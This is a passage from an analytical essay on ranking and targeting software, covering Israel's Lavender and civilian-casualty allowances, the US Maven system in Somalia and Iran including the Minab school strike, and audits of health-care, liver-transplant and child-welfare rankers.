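Public discussion of Lavender has paid much attention to its 10 percent error rate. In strikes that endanger nobody but the person targeted, those errors account for all the expected civilian deaths. When the allowance is 20 bystanders per strike, eliminating every error lowers the implied ratio of civilians to militants killed only from 22.3 to 20. Reducing the allowance to five lowers the ratio to 5.7, even at the same error rate.

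The table does not estimate what Israeli commanders believed, because several inputs are missing. Nobody outside the military knows how often a strike was expected to kill the full 20, and a strike expected to kill two implies a much smaller weight. The 90 percent accuracy figure is an average over a sample. Accuracy just above the threshold was probably lower, and would have fallen further whenever officers lowered the threshold. Targets were also sometimes absent, and if one in five had already left the house (an invented figure), the ratio for 20 bystanders would rise from 22 to about 28.

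The count of bystanders was also uncertain. According to Abraham's sources, the software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood thought to have left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighborhood counted as five people, even if nobody in that house had left or relatives had moved in. If a house counted as 20 people actually held 40, the commander would have accepted about 22 civilian deaths for each militant, but the strike would have caused about 45. That difference comes from bad data rather than from the value judgment in the allowance.

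The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that Abraham's own sources said strikes were subject to a collateral damage check. A Lavender rating therefore did not lead automatically to a strike, and the most important value judgment was in the allowance for collateral damage rather than in the rating.

### The Israeli military's reply

In April 2024 the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, The Conversation reported, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say such tools are only a very preliminary part of the process. They say legal advisers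 and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room".

The dispute grew in September 2026, when Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, the film's central claim is that the army set the number of civilian deaths it considered acceptable for each potential strike, counting a baby and an adult as one each.

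The military answered on October 1 with seven points, quoted in Ben Kimon (2026), *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said that AI had never independently selected targets, that authorized intelligence officers identified them, and that operational commanders decided whether to strike. It also said that binding directives had never given "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It added that the witnesses mostly knew the early intelligence stages, which come before a strike is planned and approved.

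The last point is the military's strongest, because an analyst who reviews phone records may not know what a lawyer or commander later checked. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) and *NAZA's allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026), both critical of the film, make much the same objection. This objection is a weaker answer to the testimony about the ratings and the 20-second checks, because that testimony concerns the witnesses' own part of the work.

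The denials are also consistent with much of what the officers described. If a person approves a rating after 20 seconds, the software has not selected the target "independently". An allowance of 20 civilian deaths is not "automatic authorization" if a commander must still sign. The military's claim that its directives required independent checks and the officers' claim that they barely made any could both be true.

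### What other evidence confirms

In a talk at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool for finding unknown members of an armed group. It started from the known members, calculated features of the people around them, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The Guardian reported on a recording of the talk in April 2024. The talk is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it used AI to identify militants, and this evidence does not depend on anonymous sources. However, it does not show how the army used Lavender in 2023.

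The New York Times published the strongest separate evidence on the allowances in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing military records. It reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike, including when the target was a junior fighter. In earlier Gaza wars, the limit had sometimes been five and had rarely reached ten. The newspaper also found that the military often estimated how many people were in a building from phone activity in the wider area. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had followed the law.

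The Times also reported a daily limit that Abraham's 2024 account had not described. On October 8 the army allowed its strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and two days later it removed that limit. The military's 2026 denial that it ever approved a strike expected to kill 500 people does not address this daily limit. Unlike a limit on each strike, a daily limit gives staff a reason to compare targets, because civilians endangered in one strike count against the total allowed for the others. In November 2023, according to the Times, the army began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a junior fighter.

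*NAZA* adds witnesses, but it provides less independent confirmation than the number of soldiers in it, 24, suggests. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that most of the soldiers were intelligence officers and that the filmmakers had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. Some of the 24 may therefore be among the six from 2024. The filmmakers also conclude that the purpose of the strikes was to kill civilians. The allowances alone can't establish that, because an army may accept an enormous number of deaths without wanting them. The law can forbid the strikes in either case.

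In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed 8,900 named Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 percent. The true share of fighters is probably higher because the database leaves out fighters the military could not name. The 17 percent figure is consistent with the testimony about high allowances for civilian deaths, but it doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy, because it covers deaths from every kind of attack and includes people killed alongside the targets.

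Several insiders, an official's recorded talk and a separate newspaper investigation make it likely that the army ranked people, changed the threshold and accepted far more civilian deaths than before. The 10 percent error rate is much less certain, because it comes from officers' accounts of an internal test, and nobody outside the army has seen the test's sample, definitions or results. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

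Legal judgments are limited by the same gap. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates the law of war. The reported practice of checking little more than a target's sex would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Judging a particular strike would also require the target's rating, the evidence the reviewer opened, the estimated number of bystanders and the military advantage the commander expected. The military says its assessments after strikes have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, but it has not released Lavender's ratings, thresholds or logs, so outsiders cannot compare them with those assessments.

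## Reports on the Maven system in Somalia and Iran

American officials have publicly demonstrated the Maven Smart System, their military's main AI targeting platform, and given figures for how much it speeds up their work. They have published much less about how it ranks targets. Since the war with Iran began in February 2026, reporters have added some details, mostly from unnamed sources.

The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The data company Palantir took over. Project Maven also produces software that finds objects in drone and satellite images, and staff use the Maven Smart System to view those results alongside other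 intelligence. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

### What Maven marks and ranks

The image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets on the user's screen. The boxes don't rank the targets, but software of this kind normally gives each detection a confidence score and draws a box only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of farm trucks marked by mistake but leaves more rocket launchers unmarked.

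Maven also ranks ways to attack a target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a marked target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to CSIS, an algorithm can propose and rank these options, and the user can then order the strike from the same screen.

Suppose a staff has to choose between two aircraft (all the figures are invented):

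| | Aircraft X | Aircraft Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to strike | 6 | 14 |
| Distance in kilometers | 60 | 140 |
| Fuel needed in kilograms | 400 | 900 |
| Smallest bomb on board in kilograms | 900 | 110 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 8 | 1 |

Aircraft X is better in the first three rows, the only ones shown in the demonstrations. A nearer aircraft usually arrives sooner and burns less fuel, so these rows mostly measure the same thing, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Choosing X is right only if striking eight minutes earlier is worth more than seven lives. It might be if the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, but hardly if it is a parked truck. Time, distance and fuel also don't show how sure the staff are about the target or when anyone last checked it.

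However, a demonstration doesn't show the full system. CSIS writes that commanders also need to see where civilians are, and that Maven brings this information into the same interface. Staff may also estimate civilian harm at another step. It is unclear whether the algorithm that ranks the means of attack takes civilian locations or harm estimates into account.

The best public measure of Maven's speed comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting staff of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS believes the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercise result supports the claim about speed but does not show how many of the targets were wrong.

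### How the staff ordered targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the platform existed. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the system, reported in March that Maven was providing "real-time targeting and target prioritisation" and that Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in it (reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

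These reports make it likely that software helped rank targets in a real campaign, but they do not explain what made a target a priority. The software may have applied a list that a commander had approved, like the high-payoff target list in Army doctrine, in which case a named officer would be responsible for the ranking. It may instead have learned from records of earlier targets. Or planners may have asked a language model which sites mattered most, and then nobody may ever have stated a rule.

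Early coverage seems to have overstated Claude's part in choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that simplifies the operator's work and helps Maven's other components work together. According to the article, which relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Claude does not directly recommend targets. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage also predate large language models.

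Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyzes American satellite imagery, described a broader role for language models in general. He told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, that these models can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help develop possible courses of action. Both accounts could be right. A one-page summary of 5,000 detections leaves most of them out, so it affects what planners consider even if it contains no recommendations.

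Claude may not stay in the system. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. If a language model does influence the order of targets, replacing it could change that order even if commanders' priorities stayed the same.

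Staff manage targets in Maven with a Palantir application called the Target Workbench. *The Left-Click Slaughter*, a blog post by dredkouneskiphd, describes a prioritized queue of target cards that an operator approves with a left click. A blog is a weak source for this, but if the description is accurate, officers see targets in queue order and may not reach the end on a busy day.

Joshi's criticism of the campaign also bears on the ranking. Defense One quotes him as seeing "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. A target can only be important for some purpose. If planners had not worked out how destroying missile sites or naval bases would end the war on acceptable terms, a ranking by importance would have had the same weakness as the body count in Vietnam, even with accurate data.

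### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is the one place where anyone has compared civilian deaths before and after Maven arrived. According to Manson's reporting, the military introduced the image-recognition software at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years before that month with the two years after. The article was a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from reports of alleged strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results, and the deaths per strike in the third row follow from them:

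| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

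The higher rate is weak evidence that individual strikes had become more likely to harm civilians. The fractions in the table fit 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harming civilians. With those counts, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance more than one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, but Maven is only one possible cause.

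President Trump also loosened the rules in March 2017, when he designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2019) reported that this lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, even if the person did not threaten the United States, as the earlier rules had required. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". He also said that the military treated men of fighting age as legitimate targets if it saw them with suspected al-Shabaab members in places it considered supportive of the group. US Africa Command disputed this description of its standards.

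The timing suggests that the rules mattered a great deal. The military counted 14 strikes in 2016 and 35 in 2017, a rise of 150 percent in the year the rules changed. Maven was in Somalia for at most the last month of 2017. The military counted 47 strikes in 2018, the first full year with Maven, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). That was a rise of 34 percent, although the pace picked up again in early 2019.

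Because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, the "before" period in Shabibi's comparison mixes strict and loose rules. A better comparison would use only strikes made after the rules were loosened in March 2017, with and without Maven. Even that would not account for other changes that Bot Mutiny lists from the article, including the approval of strikes at lower levels of command and greater use of private contractors.

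The two causes may also have worked together. Looser rules make more people eligible for attack, and detection software helps find them, much as a broader definition of a target made Lavender more useful in Gaza. Shabibi considers the increase in strikes consistent with Maven's goals of finding more targets and doing so faster. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to the article, establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

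In any case, the comparison provides little evidence about rankings, because the software in Somalia detected objects in video and its main risk was bad data. Manson reports that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate at detection in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

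Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven is known to have played a part. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected the vehicle even if Barakat's account is true, but someone still had to decide within minutes whether the people in it were fighters.

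### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Several people told the Washington Post that the school was on an American target list, so the missiles do not seem to have gone astray (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The error began with an old record. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrance. The school also had a website and years of online activity, according to a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian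 girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. One source told CNN that a separate American surveillance tool detected the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the target database.

There were warnings that the database was out of date. The software that staff use to develop targets displayed alerts to verify old intelligence again, The New Arab reports. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, two sources said in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

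The missiles hit late in the morning. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, and a local prosecutor later put the total at 156.

The public evidence shows bad data and a decision to put speed ahead of checking, but not a faulty ranking formula. An accurate record would have kept the school off the list, and a competent officer who followed up the alerts could have found the fence, the separate entrance and the website. Nothing public indicates how the software scored the site or which other sites it ranked lower. Even if Maven recommended the school, any sensible ranking of naval bases would have included a building recorded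 as part of one.

Maven's exact part in the strike is unclear. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch center for international law, cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven with Claude. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common human error in war. But Defense One argues that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could check it. These explanations are compatible. Staff using paper files could have struck the same building from the same old record, but they would have had more trouble preparing 1,000 targets for one day, and so less reason to skip checks on that scale.

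Skipping many checks at once also increases the overall risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 records are out of date and each has a 1 percent chance of being for a site that is a school or clinic. An officer looking at one record might find 1 percent tolerable when the war is about to start. Across all 200, assuming the errors are independent, the chance that at least one site is a school or clinic is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A commander who waives the checks for the whole list is accepting that 87 percent risk, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

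Users can ignore an alert, whereas a hard constraint takes a site off the list until someone checks it again. US Army doctrine already limits how old information may be before an attack. If the software had excluded every site whose record was older than a set age, a commander in a hurry could still have put a site back, but only by making an explicit decision to do so. The drawback is that some real missile sites with old records would have survived the first day.

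Just Security explains that the Revolutionary Guard's naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the main factual dispute concerns the school building. The Asser Institute considers the breach of the duty to take precautions so apparent that the people responsible could hardly deny having accepted the risk to civilians. That argument is strong for anyone who saw the warnings and disregarded them, but much weaker for an officer later in the process who received only the coordinates. The published accounts do not establish who knew what.

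### The military's case for Maven

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, and the military treats Maven as an aid to their decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps planners do hours or days of work in seconds. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

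The attack in Minab gives this argument some support. One part of the American military had noticed the change at the school, but another was using a record that predated it. Maven is meant to bring such scattered information together on one screen. If it had connected the surveillance finding to the target record, it might have shown planners a school where they expected a naval building. An up-to-date no-strike list could also have stopped the attack automatically.

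But planners also had alerts prompting them to check, and commanders bypassed those alerts. Showing people better information prevents harm only if they have the time and the orders to act on it.

Staff could use the time Maven saves to check targets more carefully. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analyzing it. As a hypothetical example, a staff with 100 working hours a day could prepare ten targets if each took nine hours of data collection and one hour of checking. If software cut the nine hours to half an hour, the staff could still prepare ten targets and spend nine and a half hours checking each, or keep the one-hour check and prepare 66. In Iran the military reported its success mainly as a number of targets struck, which suggests that it used much of the saved time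 to prepare more targets.

### Civilian protection and the unpublished inquiry

The error in the record dated from about a decade before the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection work. The cuts may have made it harder to catch, because the plans the administration dropped included mapping where civilians were. But people doing that mapping would have prevented the strike only if commanders in a hurry had listened to them.

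On March 7 Trump said without evidence that Iran had carried out the attack. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said a day later that it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The military's early assessments pointed to the United States within a week of the strike, according to Cohen. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead an investigation, a step the military usually takes to make an inquiry more independent (Al-Monitor, 2026).

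The general submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved many possible missteps. Another source said the two reviews could have run at the same time. In July members of Congress demanded the findings, and Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October Bloomberg wrote that the report had been nearly finished for months but would not be published until after the November 3 congressional elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

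The delay matters for later strikes as well as for accountability, because staff cannot learn from findings they have not seen. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so only a handful of officers could read them while others were still choosing targets in Iran. They also said Central Command and the Pentagon had begun to restrict planning details that the services used to share.

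One of the sources linked the missing review to an earlier dispute. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. The White House and Hegseth were angry when the assessment became public, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. An analyst who remembers what happened to Kruse has a personal reason to be careful about reporting bad news, as did the advisers who graded hamlets in Vietnam.

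## Audits of civilian rankings with full access to the data

Researchers have examined the scores of rankers in health care, child welfare and policing together with the rankers' labels and the later outcomes, which let them measure the tradeoffs in those systems. No armed force is known to have given outsiders this access, so outsiders can only estimate the tradeoffs in a system like Lavender from testimony.

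In the basic test, an auditor takes people with the same score and checks whether they are alike in the way that matters, using a measure other than the label. If patients with equal scores are not equally ill, the ranking trades some patients' health for something else, and the auditor can measure how much.

### A health-care ranker trained on cost

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so many use commercial software to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors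 to consider those above the 55th.

The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, without using race as an input. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, Black patients averaged $35,541 in costs and white patients $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure at the same score, yet the hospital treated them as if they needed no more help than white patients. Their scores understated their illness because American health care spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same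 number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for this gap, including transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a swap. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This shows the size of the gap, but the swap used patients' race, so it does not predict what a better label would achieve. For that, the researchers trained three new models without race and compared the 3 percent of patients whom each ranked highest:

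| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The table quantifies a tradeoff that nobody had stated. If the hospital switched from the first label to the third, the patients it reached would account for about four percentage points more of all the illness and about four points less of all the spending, and the Black share of the group would nearly double. A hospital might reasonably choose any of the three labels, but managers who had only the score could not have made that choice knowingly.

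Cost was an understandable choice of label because the program exists partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged products by how well they predicted cost when it compared ten leading ones, so a hospital that relied on this comparison would have found no sign of the problem.

Doctors saw information from the patients' records, but their review corrected very little, and the score still largely determined the share of Black patients enrolled. That share was 19.2 percent. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

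Here the label was at fault. The scores go back to 2013, so the product had been in use for at least six years when independent academics reported the problem in October 2019. They took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training process. The researchers and the company then began working on a better label for a future version.

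The count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. People who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count may still understate how ill Black patients are. None of the three labels measures how much the program would help a patient. The hospital assumed that the patients in greatest need would benefit most.

### The liver score and the five-year limit

Britain's system for allocating donated livers tries to predict benefit directly. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that before 2018 each liver went to a transplant center in the donor's region, which chose among its own patients by need. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced a national ranking. It expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths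 on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

For most adult patients, the ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as the patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The score excludes anything that happens after five years.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 33 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 13 with it. The transplant would give the younger patient 30 more years and the older patient 12. But the score counts only the first five years, and the younger patient would live three of those without a transplant. The older patient therefore ranks higher, with a counted gain of four years against two.

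Real patients show the same pattern. The table gives the score's median predictions, in days, for two age groups assessed at the transplant unit in Edinburgh. The groups had equally severe liver disease on the standard British index.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

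Both groups come close to the five-year limit (1,826 days) after a transplant, so their predicted survival differs by only 26 days. Without a transplant, it differs by 598 days. Almost all of the older group's advantage therefore comes from their shorter predicted survival while waiting. The score was meant to measure benefit, but it mostly measures urgency because the limit removes most of what younger patients would gain.

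The limit works against the scheme's stated aim of gaining more years of life, although putting the most urgent patients first is defensible, and a 65-year-old with nine months to live has a strong claim. The rankings used in the United States and in the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe rely on measures of disease severity and do not favor older patients in this way. The advantage for older patients may also be partly due to biases in waiting-list records, which could make their predicted survival too short.

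Before the change, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer for a liver transplant than people over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, which cites figures obtained by the BBC. Afterwards the gap was 156 days. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were.

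Doctors and researchers outside the transplant authority did much to expose these problems. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter by Attia, Rowe and colleagues in the Lancet, called for more transparency in March 2023, nearly five years after the scheme began. In the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. Even the charities that criticize the score accept that fewer people now die before they get a liver. About 700 people are on the list at a time, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year.

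NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and its monitoring committee adjusted the score after noticing an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. Neither change removed the five-year limit. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups to the scheme's five-year review, explains that the designers chose the limit because they lacked longer-term data. The groups argue that more data now exist and that NHS Blood and Transplant should consider counting later years.

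They also ask it to include quality of life, which the score leaves out. Some patients told the charities that they had been too ill to work or sleep for years, and some had considered suicide while waiting. Collecting more survival data could correct the liver score's label, which stops at five years. But before the score could include quality of life, someone would have to decide how many days of life a year of severe illness is worth.

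### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a ranker called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible neglect, the software scores each child in the household from 1 to 20, and a call screener decides whether to investigate. (State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool does not affect those.)

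Allegheny County wants to find children in danger, but nobody records true rates of maltreatment. The first version of its tool instead predicted whether a child would be taken from home within two years and whether someone would report the child again. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the developers dropped the second prediction. Repeated calls often come from custody disputes, and Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage. Hospital records of children's injuries also suggested that the second prediction added nothing useful. The developers made this change themselves after about two years, when they replaced the first version.

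The developers also tested the remaining label against hospital records, because a model trained on removals might only predict what officials do. Children in referrals that the tool marked as high-risk had 1.73 times the odds of later hospital treatment for an injury. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, so the mark was a weaker sign of later injury for Black children. The developers also checked for a link with cancer, which abuse does not cause. They found no strong link overall, but marked children who were not Black had 1.68 times the odds of cancer treatment. Part of the link with injuries may therefore reflect something other than abuse, such as general ill health or how often families use the hospital.

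Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023) then audited a later version for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *The Devil is in the Details*. The county gave them the model's weights and records close to its original training data. The auditors looked for decisions that the developers had presented as technical but that changed which families the tool flagged.

One decision was to give the whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. If that score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. A family reported over concern about a five-year-old who scores 5 would still get the label if a 15-year-old brother scored 18.

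This makes the threshold much less selective than it looks. By design, 15 percent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.85³) of including at least one such child. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller, but the developers found that 24 percent of referrals met the high-risk rule. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the rule covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others. Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

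The developers also chose to include permanent records from county databases, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been on juvenile probation. This was true of 27 percent of Black households and 9 percent of others. The county's stated goal was to use as much information as possible. But when the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, its accuracy barely changed. The chance that it would rank a child who was later removed from home above one who was not fell from 73.9 to 73.7 percent. Since the model was about as accurate either way, the decision to use the data was a judgment about how long a record should count against a family.

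Removing all the permanent marks would still have left most of the racial gap. In referrals that named five or more people, the tool recommended investigating Black households 17.4 percentage points more often. Without the marks, the difference would have been 15.6 points.

The audit thus found faults in the weights and the threshold seven years after the tool's launch. The county did not comment on the paper before its publication but has since offered evidence in the tool's favor. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), from the county's Department of Human Services, summarizes work by Stanford researchers who compared the county's decisions before and after the tool was introduced. The gap between Black and white children shrank by 32 percent for investigations and disappeared for removals, although neither change was statistically significant. The summary also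 cites a second analysis of Allegheny data, which found significant reductions in both gaps, and a randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado, in which the gap in investigations fell by half.

The Stanford comparison is weaker evidence than the Colorado trial, because the period after the tool's introduction included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and the county also changed other policies. These findings are compatible with the audit because they compare the tool with the staff's earlier decisions, while the audit compares it with other ways of building the same tool. The tool may have made decisions less unequal than before and still have flagged more Black families than necessary.

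Allegheny County was still using its family screening tool in October 2026. The county's Department of Human Services described the score in a 2024 document as the probability that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". A parent who reads the web page would not learn that the score predicts a court's decision.

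Two papers question who chose what the score should predict. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's official record, which describes community engagement as a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. The county's process evaluation names staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders, but not parents whom the county had investigated. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews research on child-welfare rankers more broadly and finds that predicting maltreatment makes them focus on a family's problems and overlook its strengths. A grandmother who could take the children in for a month might matter a great deal to a caseworker, but a model gives her availability little weight if it does not help to predict removals.

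### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

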